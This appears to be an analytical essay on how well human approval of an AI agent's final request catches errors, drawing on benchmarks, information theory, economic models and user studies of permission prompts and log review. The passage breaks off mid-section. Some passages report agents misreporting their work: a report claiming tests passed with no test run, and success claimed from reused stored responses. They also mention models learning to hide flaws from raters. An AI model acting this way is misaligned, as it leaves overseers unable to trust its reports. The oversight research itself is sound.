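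On a corrected version of the benchmark, adding confirmation raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58.0% to 68.7% on airline tasks and from 66.9% to 80.5% on retail tasks. Adding the reminders instead helped about as much, raising the rates to 68.0% and 80.8%. Stronger models gained less from the full safeguard. On airline tasks, GPT-5 rose from 78.9% to 82.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 72.1% to 80.3%. On retail tasks, GPT-5 gained less than two percentage points and Claude lost about one.

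This experiment is better evidence than the regression because Cuadron and colleagues reran the agents with the check in place, and the agents completed more tasks correctly. However, the approver was a language model playing the customer, which was given written instructions stating exactly what the customer wanted and was not subject to boredom.

### Do the findings conflict?

Deviations in searches, notes and plans matter little in the regression because it includes how many lookups the agent made, but not what the agent looked up or concluded. The result is therefore consistent with errors usually beginning in these steps.

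A wrong parameter doesn't show up in the regression if the number of calls is right. In the cartridge run, the agent makes one purchase, as would an agent that bought the right model. If both also make the same number of searches, d₁ and d₂ are both zero, and the regression shows no deviation even though the order is useless to the office. An error made while reading can also appear in the regression as a missing state-changing call, as when an agent misreads the refund policy and wrongly turns a customer away.

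Some of the contrast also comes from how the benchmark scores runs. Yao and colleagues count a run as successful if the final database matches the annotated one and the agent's replies contain the required information. An extra lookup doesn't change the database, so it can't fail the run directly, but an extra refund almost certainly will. A run can pass even if the agent processed a return without the confirmation that the shop's rules require. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that scoring only the final state doesn't account for how the agent reached it.

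Errors in the original benchmark may have strengthened the contrast further. Cuadron and colleagues found an airline task whose annotated answer called for issuing a $150 certificate, against the airline's policy. An agent that correctly issued nothing would be scored as both deviating in a state-changing call and failing the task.

Qi and colleagues annotated agent runs from a closely related benchmark, recording where in the agent's work the critical error arose. In the customer-service runs, 60.7% of critical errors arose in reasoning, 14.8% in planning, 13.5% in reading an observation and only 6.1% in the action itself. For most of the wrong actions in those runs, therefore, the agent correctly carried out a conclusion that was already wrong, though it may have reached that conclusion only a step or two before.

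In one of their airline cases, a customer wanted to change the flights in a reservation and upgrade to business class if $200 would cover it. Upgrading both flights cost too much, so at step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152 and asked the customer to confirm. The airline's policy required the same cabin class for every flight in a reservation. When the agent submitted the change at step 27, the system priced both flights as business class, for $725. The payment failed because the customer's gift card didn't hold that much. The agent took this for a payment problem, kept trying other ways to pay, and then handed the customer over to a human.

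A count of state-changing calls would register this error only from step 27 onwards, when the agent repeatedly tried to change the booking. The annotators and the tracing method both placed it at step 25, when the agent asked the customer for approval. The agent was right to ask at that point, but the customer couldn't spot the mistake because they knew their budget but not the airline's cabin rule.

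The two sets of evidence are therefore compatible. The simulated customers in *τ-bench* had their own wishes in writing, so they could reject an action that contradicted those wishes, wherever in the run the mistake arose. But they had to rely on the agent or its safeguard to get the company's rules right.

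## What can be judged from the final request alone

The airline customer didn't know the cabin rule, so reading the $152 offer more carefully wouldn't have helped. Treating approval as inference helps show how much any approver could learn from a request. The approver has some evidence and must work out from it whether the action is wrong.

Let E be whether the proposed action is wrong, H the history of the run, and R the request. The agent writes R from H, so R can repeat, shorten or distort what H contains about E, but can't add to it. This gives

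I(E; R) ≤ I(E; H)

Here I(E; R) is the mutual information between E and R, the average amount by which seeing R reduces uncertainty about E. Nobody can learn more about whether the action is wrong from the request than from the whole history. The two sides are equal only if the request keeps everything in the history that bears on E. The inequality requires R to come from H alone. If the software looks up the current price while displaying the request, that price is new evidence and can reveal an error that the history couldn't.

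The statistician David Blackwell proved that adding noise to someone's evidence can't reduce the lowest expected loss they can achieve, whatever the decision, as *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) explains. *Argus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on long tasks, gives a short proof that having an agent's full record can't make someone's best decision worse than having only the final output. They can always reduce the record to that output and decide as they would have from the output alone. The full record makes some decision better whenever two records produce the same output but call for different responses.

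In one run of the cartridge order, the agent checks the dispensers' manual, finds that they take F-200 cartridges, and asks to buy them. In another, it passes over the note about F-210 and makes the same request, word for word. The approver should accept the first request and refuse the second, but any rule based on the request alone treats them the same.

These results describe an approver with unlimited time. *Argus* adds that a raw record can be too large, out of date or contradictory to use efficiently, so a person given 200 steps may make a worse decision than if they had seen only one line.

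### What the approver already knows

The approver also has private knowledge, K, which may be missing from the agent's history. Suppose a colleague bought cartridges yesterday and put them in a cupboard. The agent could read every file correctly, choose the right model at the best price and still propose a useless purchase. An approver who has seen the cupboard replies "we already have some". No log of the run contains that error, so R and K together can reveal more about E than H does. But for any given K, the full history still tells the approver at least as much as the request:

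I(E; R | K) ≤ I(E; H | K)

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which the user and the agent each hold half of what the decision requires. The user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

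| Computer | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Refusing is worth zero. If the agent always asks but doesn't say which code it has, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the agent includes the code's version in the request, the user can approve only when the versions match, and the average rises to 2. An agent that decided alone would average 0.5 at best.

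Garber and colleagues also prove that if the agent knows everything the user knows, asking the user adds nothing. The proof assumes a perfectly rational agent with the same goals as the user. Real agents overlook evidence they have already read, so an approver who knows nothing more than the agent can still catch an error if they can see that evidence.

### A thousand requests

To see how much this limit can matter, suppose that 80 of 1,000 requests propose a wrong action. The approver could spot 30 of these errors from the request and their own knowledge. The other 50 are detectable, if at all, only from the path the agent took, and context about that path would make 35 of them detectable. This example ignores, for now, any right actions that the approver refuses by mistake.

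| What the approver sees and catches | Wrong actions stopped | Requests passed | Wrong actions among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 0 | 1,000 | 80 (8.0%) |
| Request only, 80% of visible errors caught | 24 | 976 | 56 (5.7%) |
| Request only, all visible errors caught | 30 | 970 | 50 (5.2%) |
| Request and context, all detectable errors caught | 65 | 935 | 15 (1.6%) |

An approver who catches all visible errors instead of 80% of them stops only six more wrong actions. Measures that only make people read the request more carefully, such as a red warning or a delay before the button works, can therefore stop at most six more here.

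Mutual information expresses the same limit in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Before seeing anything, the approver has about 0.40 bits of uncertainty about a request. Seeing the request alone can reduce this by at most 0.12 bits, and seeing it with context can reduce it by 0.29 bits.

Context raises the number of detectable errors to 65, but it also gives the approver more to read, so they may catch a smaller share. Without context they stopped 24 errors, so to do better they must catch more than 37% of the 65. An approver whose catch rate fell from 80% to 40% would stop 26, slightly more than without context, while one whose rate fell to 30% would stop only about 20.

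The extra reading may not lower the catch rate equally for both kinds of error. If it cuts the rate for visible errors from 80% to 50%, the approver stops 15 of the 30 visible errors instead of 24, and comes out ahead by stopping more than nine of the other 35, which is only about a quarter of them.

The result depends heavily on how many errors are visible in the final request. If 70 of the 80 errors had been visible, an approver who caught 80% of them would have stopped 56. If context had then exposed seven of the other ten, the approver would have had to catch more than 73% of the 77 detectable errors to stop more than that. How many errors are visible also depends on how much the approver already knows.

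### The cost of refusing a right action

An approver who refused everything would stop all 80 wrong actions but also block all 920 right ones, so the number of wrong actions stopped isn't enough to judge an arrangement. Suppose that with the request alone, the approver wrongly refuses 2% of right actions, or about 18. With context, they catch 60% of the 65 detectable errors, or 39, but the added detail also gives them more to worry about, so they refuse 5% of right actions, or 46. With context, the approver therefore stops 15 more wrong actions and blocks about 28 more right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong action does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

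If a final-sale order is wrongly refused on Monday, correcting the mistake takes a few minutes of checking, while a wrong purchase costs $348. By Thursday, the same refusal could leave the office without filters. Context can also reduce wrong refusals. An order for 12 cartridges looks like a mistake to someone who remembers buying six and doesn't know there is now a second dispenser.

Wrong refusals also explain why a careful approver lets the 50 hidden errors through. The approver may know that about 5% of the requests that look fine are wrong, but can't tell which. Refusing every request that looks fine would block 920 right actions to stop 50 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than 18 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. In most offices, then, the sensible policy is to approve whatever looks fine.

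### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, a principal, such as a chief executive, can carry out one of several projects or none. With probability p, she learns what the projects are worth, and she can raise p by putting in more effort. Her subordinate learns it with probability q.

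If the principal is informed about the projects, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because it benefits her on average and a project she picked blindly could be a disaster. She always has formal authority, but he has real authority when only he is informed. This happens in (1 − p)q of cases, where p is the probability that she is informed and q is the probability that he is. If p is 10% and q is 90%, he in effect decides 81% of the time.

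Her payoff is

pB + (1 − p)qαB − g(p)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, α is the fraction of B that she can expect from his favourite, and g(p) is the cost of informing herself. Raising p is therefore worth (1 − αq)B per unit. If α and q are both 0.95, this is less than a tenth of B. If α is only 0.5, it is more than half. A principal thus has good reason to check less as her subordinate becomes better informed and closer to her in what he wants, and someone whose agent has bought the right thing twenty times is in much the same position.

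Overload and urgency weaken the approver's control further. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only once the document is finished usually end up rubber-stamping it. An approver who first sees an agent's run when the purchase request arrives is in the same position.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the formal sign-off. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), for approval to be more than a formality, an approver needs access to the relevant evidence and objections, the ability to request further checks, and the power to override or escalate a recommendation. Final-only approval guarantees the power to refuse but doesn't supply the evidence an approver needs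 to decide when to refuse.

The economic model explains less well why the proposal is wrong. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate proposes an inferior project because it suits him, perhaps by helping his career or sparing him work. If his interests matched the principal's exactly, she would lose nothing by rubber-stamping his proposals, because he either knows what the projects are worth or prefers to admit that he doesn't. A shopping agent gains nothing from F-200 cartridges, but it can be confident and mistaken. Better pay or more independence can improve the subordinate's work in the model, but neither would have made the agent heed the facilities note.

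One of their ideas does carry over. A principal who knows that some project would harm her can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her verifiable information that rules that project out. The office could likewise refuse any cartridge order without proof that the cartridge fits the printer. This works whether or not the agent has a motive, but the approver has to know in advance which mistake to guard against.

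### When both sides want the same thing

Unequal information can cause harm without any conflict of interest. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes this point about principals and agents in general, and Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyzes the case of a warehouse robot and its human operator, who share the same payoff.

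The robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. To her, a safe retrieval is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, and she puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. Her expected payoff from going ahead is

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

She would therefore let the robot proceed. She would stop it only if she thought a hazard was at least 34% likely. Since asking her has a downside and wouldn't change her decision, the robot goes ahead. In 70% of such cases, the stack topples into the aisle.

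If the robot and the operator both understood a request as a warning, the operator would stop the robot whenever it asked. The same approach works in the file-deletion example. If the agent runs version 1.0 code immediately and asks only about version 2.0 code, the operator can tell from the request which version it has. This raises the average from 1 to 1.75 without any other communication.

Final-only approval loses this signal because the agent asks before every irreversible action, however the run has gone, so the approver of the cartridge order learns nothing from being asked. If twelve working cartridges are worth $600, a right purchase at $348 gains $252 and a wrong one loses $348, so refusing makes sense only if the chance of an error exceeds 42%. The approver would need a quite specific suspicion to raise their estimate of that chance from 5% to 42%.

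### Take it or leave it

What an approver accepts also depends on what happens if they refuse. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied referendums in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget. Voters can accept it or fall back on a status quo set by law, but they can't propose their own.

A voter who would like to spend $10 million, and judges other budgets by how far they are from that, will accept up to $12 million if the fallback is $8 million and up to $20 million if the fallback is zero. An official who knows her preferences and wants the largest possible budget will propose the most she will accept. With many voters the official needs a majority, but as long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget that passes and can increase it. Romer and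 Rosenthal give the example of replacing a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

An approver of an agent's action also sees one proposal and can't choose among the alternatives. The consequences of rejecting it can get worse while the agent works. On Monday the office can turn down a mediocre lot of filter cartridges and look again, but by Thursday afternoon it may have to choose between that lot and no filters.

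A shopping agent differs from the official in motive and knowledge. It has no motive to make a purchase bigger for its own sake and doesn't calculate the worst offer the user would accept, so there is no reason to expect its proposals to sit at that limit. The user can also usually ask for something else. The voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model know what they are getting and would vote for the smaller budget if anyone offered it, whereas the approver of the F-200 order doesn't know that a better option exists. That model explains why people approve proposals they can see are poor, but hidden errors get through because the proposal looks good.

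But someone else in the transaction may have the official's motive. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, for example, a seller who gets a product into the top row of a page can influence which proposal reaches the user and charge more for the product.

### Facts that never reach the approver

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can withhold any of them but can't lie. If the buyer can tell when a fact is missing, the buyer assumes it is as bad as it could be. The salesman therefore does better to reveal any fact that is less bad than that, so nothing relevant stays hidden.

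The outcome changes if the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N facts. Milgrom shows that in one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own strategy, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts. The buyer expects this and assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported.

An approval request contains a few facts from a run that may have produced dozens, and the approver can't tell what is missing. The omissions can do damage even if the agent isn't trying to win approval. Suppose the run produced 40 facts, two of which contradict the agent's belief, and the request has room for three. Three facts drawn at random would leave out both contradictions 85% of the time. The agent's own selection is likely to be worse than random, since Wang and colleagues found that agents in failed runs often never mention contradicting evidence.

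The approver can't correct for omissions by being suspicious, as Milgrom's buyer does. The buyer's suspicion makes the salesman disclose facts because he knows that silence will count against him. An agent that passed over the facilities note doesn't know it has anything to disclose. And since most of what a request omits is irrelevant, an approver who treated every omission as bad news would refuse nearly everything.

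Training could make agents more like the salesman. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when the people who rate a model's work during training see only part of it, the model can learn to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws. Such a model would choose what to report much as the salesman does, whether or not one calls that a motive.

### Errors an approver can catch from the request

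An approver can catch an error only if the request, read with what they know, looks different from the request that a correct run would have produced. For an attentive approver, that gives the following limits:

| Error | What would expose it | Can final-only approval catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The price, date or quantity breaks a stated limit | The request and the task | Yes |
| The recipient or item conflicts with a fact outside the task | The request and that fact | Yes, if the approver knows the fact and remembers it |
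| The user no longer needs the action | The user's circumstances | Yes, if the approver knows them, even when the log shows nothing |
| The agent misread the goal | The user's intention | Yes, if the action visibly differs from what the user meant |
| The agent holds a false belief that its own evidence contradicts | The evidence in the run | Only if the approver already knows the truth |
| The agent filtered out a better option or never found it | The search and the shortlist | Only if the approver knows of that option |
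| Every source the agent read was wrong | A check outside the run | Only if the approver already knows the truth |

Much of the table depends on who approves. The person who set the task knows what they meant by it and what is in the cupboard. A colleague covering for them, or a program, may know neither, so for that approver the answers in the second, third and fourth rows are closer to "no".

Seeing the agent's earlier steps would help an approver catch the false belief and the missing option, but it would not help when every source was wrong. If the manufacturer's own page lists F-200 for a dispenser that takes F-210, an approver could read every step of the run and find no mistake, because someone would have to check the dispenser itself to discover the error.

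## What people miss when they approve actions or read logs

An approver may say yes even when a request contains enough information to expose an error. Some approvers don't read the request, while others read it carefully and still miss the error. Fewer requests may help those who have stopped reading. An approver who has read every line and found it convincing needs other information or more knowledge of the subject.

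The share of wrong actions that an approver stops is the product of three fractions:

share stopped = v × l × r

Here v is the share of wrong actions whose error is visible in the material the approver receives, l is the share of those errors that the approver looks at, and r is the share they recognise after looking. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, l × r was mostly 80%. Experiments with people suggest this figure is optimistic.

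### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

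Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the company's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

The danger was in the text of the command, so v was 1 and the experiment measured l × r. It therefore doesn't show how approvers cope with missing context. The F-200 cartridge order contains no alarming text, and a tester who caught every dangerous command might still approve it.

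The testers probably missed most of the dangerous commands because they didn't look. Someone who can recognise a dangerous command at the fifth prompt can still recognise one at the sixtieth, so a catch rate that falls during the session suggests fading attention. But tiredness explains only a small part of the result. If the testers had kept up their early catch rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands and avoided only 36 of their 910 misses. Most testers who saw the command early also approved it. They may have brought the habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work, or felt that nothing was at stake in a test environment.

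Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the result supports its decision to let an automated reviewer answer most prompts. It doesn't list the commands, so readers can't check whether the danger was plain. It also doesn't explain how it chose when to make the swap. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the decline partly reflects a change in who was being measured. With a sample this large, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way, but people guarding their own code might do better.

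### Approval rates and fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless. If one command in a hundred were harmful, a perfect approver would still approve 99%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything automatically. The experiment is more informative than the approval rate because it tests what people do when the command is bad.

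Irreversible commands are hard to watch for partly because they are rare. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 355,942 actions from real coding sessions and found that only 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as forced pushes and recursive deletes. Someone approving every action would review about 300 others for each one that matched.

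Many users deal with the volume of approval prompts by reducing it. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Reading prompts carefully doesn't help with commands and sessions that skip them.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle agents' requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose several answers. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said they read nothing when a delivery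 was due in three hours.

In the survey, 76.6% of people said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This works when a dangerous request looks dangerous or out of place. The approver would probably read the cartridge order carefully because it spends money, but it is also the kind of request they expect.

The volunteers were describing their own habits, and such accounts can be too favourable. In the survey, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, while a far smaller share of Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command. The two groups differ, so the gap is only a reason to be cautious about relying on self-reports.

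Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions under one of three arrangements. Either the person approved each action, an automated reviewer did, or the agent followed rules the person had written in advance. The rules blocked the least overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user wanted. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the action came up, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

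### Reading the work and missing the defect

In Anthropic's experiment, one careful look would probably have been enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied defects that take more effort to recognise. They asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the project's automatic checks, and a comment explained the fault. In the last two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input.

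Participants could read the requirements and the code, question the agent, and run the code on their own inputs. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. So they had everything they needed to find the silent defects, but had to work out what to look for.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through the session didn't make their confidence predict any better whether they had found the defect.

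Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Some participants ran only generic checks, some never tried an input that would expose the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

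A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases involved only six people. Across all task orders, catch rates before and after a visible failure were almost identical, at 39% and 40%.

### Errors in long logs

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested whether people can find errors by reading an agent's log. They ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies. All three used Microsoft's Magentic-UI prototype, which shows a log of the agent's plan and steps, with summaries and screenshots.

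In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people who delegate work often do. The agent had to add a pizza to an online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

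The aquarium errors were small and easy to overlook. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

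In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have exposed the error, because the log was wrong and the participant had to check the cart to find out.

Participants found the logs long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result. Some saw a warning sign but carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

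### Three ways to summarise a run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried shorter displays. Participants saw a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was right. They could always open the full log, but started from one of three summaries:

- Flowchart presented the agent's main actions as boxes joined in order.
- Citation explained the answer in prose, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
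- Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

For the cartridge run, Flowchart would show the agent opening last year's order, filtering the catalogue and comparing three lots. Specification would check off the price and delivery date, and might list the assumption that the dispensers take the same cartridge as last year.

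| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they would have followed a similar process. Flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. Opening last year's order is a sensible way to find a cartridge model, so the cartridge run would also look reasonable.

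The ranking of the displays is tentative. Each display had its own tasks, which may have differed in difficulty, and the gap between 39% and 65% is six judgements out of 23. Specification also took longest, and participants consulted the full log more often with it than with the other displays. Some complained that it separated the answer from the process that produced it.

The eight participants who ranked the displays by how well they helped them check the agent's work put the full log first on average, ahead of Specification, because of its detail. But participants in the previous study had missed errors when using that same log.

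### Faster, more confident and no better at finding errors

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most promising features in one interface. It listed requirements and assumptions beside the full log, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant passage or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

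| Measure | Original display | New display | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when they found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they missed the error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The effect size here is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary. It includes a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For confidence after a missed error, the standard deviation was about 1.35 points, so

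g ≈ 0.96 × (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.35 ≈ 0.84

This matches the reported 0.85 apart from rounding. The time saving has a negative sign because participants took less time with the new display.

These estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants. For accuracy, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display might make people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for the time saving includes zero, and the one for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes it. The time saving of −0.65 covers only the errors that people found, and the saving over all answers was smaller, at −0.29.

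The reported averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from right answers, of which they rejected two with the original display and none with the new one. Fewer false alarms would be valuable where most actions are right, but a difference of two judgements could easily be chance.

Participants found no more errors with the new display, but they were more confident when they missed one. Their average confidence with it was higher when they accepted a wrong answer (4.82) than when they caught one (4.23). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to this misplaced confidence. They made the displays by hand from the agent's account, so the reader saw a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement.

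The setting may have hidden some benefit, because participants could use a browser freely and many did the task again themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. They were also judging answers to questions, and half of the answers were wrong, whereas most requests that reach an approver are right. Someone who expects few errors may check less carefully.

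### Watching the agent work

A person who watches the run live can intervene before an error spreads. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. They covered 16 types, including pre-selected options and hidden information, and compared agents alone, people alone, and people who supervised an agent and could override it at any time.

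The agents often missed the manipulation, or recognised it and completed the task anyway. One agent had to subscribe to a content creator's page. A trick question made consent to personalised advertising look necessary, and the agent accepted without asking the user. Live supervision helped the agents avoid more of these traps.

Some manipulations still succeeded under supervision. Tang and colleagues observed attentional tunnelling, in which supervisors focus so closely on one part of the screen that they miss what happens elsewhere. Supervising also added to their mental workload. Supervisors may fall for dark patterns themselves, since people working alone did so through mental shortcuts and habit. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones may fall for fewer dark patterns, but the people supervising them have the same limits of attention.

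Oversight can also begin before the agent acts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of oversight strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. A better strategy may therefore help mainly by reducing the number of errors users face, so it is risky to rely on users to correct the errors that remain.

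### Does showing more catch more?

An approver who sees more of the run can still stop fewer errors than one who sees only the request. In the earlier example, 30 errors are visible in the request alone and 65 are visible with context. An approver who catches 80% of the visible errors would stop 24 without context. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, an approver would stop about four without context and about nine with it.

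None of these experiments made the most basic comparison, between a bare request and the same request with context. In both of the later studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, everyone could open the full log, so those studies don't show whether some context is better than none. They do give reason to doubt that adding summaries, ticks and links to a log will by itself help people find more errors.

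Extra text may also cover less of the run than it appears to. Developers often rely on the agent's final report, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with logs recorded independently of the agent. The median session had 59 actions, while the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work it had done. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although the log contained no test run. Reading such a report in full might not help an approver find the error.

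Some additions to what reviewers see do help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily identified faulty code when the automatic checks failed and a comment explained why. The warning was short, specific and came from outside the agent. Participants also had to get the code to pass the checks before submitting it. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw a dangerous command in the same kind of prompt as dozens of harmless ones, and could dismiss it with the same click.

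Showing approvers material that doesn't expose the error can make matters worse by reassuring them. Someone who sees only the one-line cartridge order may feel uneasy about knowing so little and check the dispenser. If they also see a tidy account of the search with every stated requirement ticked, they may feel that someone has already checked.

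## What to show an approver about the earlier steps

More text about a run can reassure an approver without exposing any error, so designers should choose what to add based on the errors that a bare request hides. The table lists seven kinds of information that could accompany a request, including provenance, the record of where a fact or an action's parameter came from.

| Information | Error it can expose | In the cartridge order |
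|---|---|---|
| The user's original words | The agent pursued a different task | "Cartridges for two office dispensers, under $400, by Friday" |
| The agent's interpretation and assumptions | It misread the goal or filled a gap with a guess | The dispensers take the same model as last year |
| The provenance of each parameter | A value is invented, out of date or from a poor source | F-200 comes from last year's order |
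| Rejected options and the rule that removed them | A filter removed the best option | The filter "F-200" removed every other model |
| Contradicting evidence | The agent's own run shows one of its beliefs to be false | A facilities note lists F-210 |
| What the agent did not check | A claim has nothing behind it, or every source was wrong | Nobody has looked at the dispensers |
| What nobody can undo | None, but it shows what an error would cost | Final sale |

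It helps to show approvers the user's words next to the agent's interpretation. An approver who reads "cancel my job" next to "cancel abc123, the job with the closest name" can see that the agent guessed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to deliver the best setting for a program that sorts cases into two groups. One setting got 70% of cases right and found every case of the kind the program was meant to detect. Another got 80% right but found only a third of those cases. The plan didn't define "best", so the agent chose the more accurate setting, delivered it and explained its assumption afterwards. In a second run, with a review step added, the agent asked the user before delivering. The user also chose accuracy, so the agent had guessed correctly in the first run, but without letting the user decide.

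A filter can reject hundreds of products, and few approvers would read a list of them all. The agent should instead show the filter's rule on one line and the best option it rejected on another, such as "twelve F-210s, $372".

A line about what the agent did not check can keep a true claim from misleading the approver. In another of Sun and colleagues' cases, an agent had to confirm that its software could reach a live outside service. All four checks passed, and the agent reported success. But the checks had reused a stored response, and the software had sent no live request.

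### Tracing an action back to its sources

A program can pick a few lines from a long run to show an approver by starting from the proposed action and working backwards. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, point out that one action can have several origins. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's first message. A method that looks for the single most important step will miss either the basis for the decision or the source of the booking number.

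Query-conditioned attribution takes an action, the history before it, and a question such as "Which policy governed this action?" or "Where did this booking number come from?" It returns the source, which is the step where the relevant fact or rule first appeared, and the later steps that carried it to the action.

Liu and colleagues score the steps as follows:

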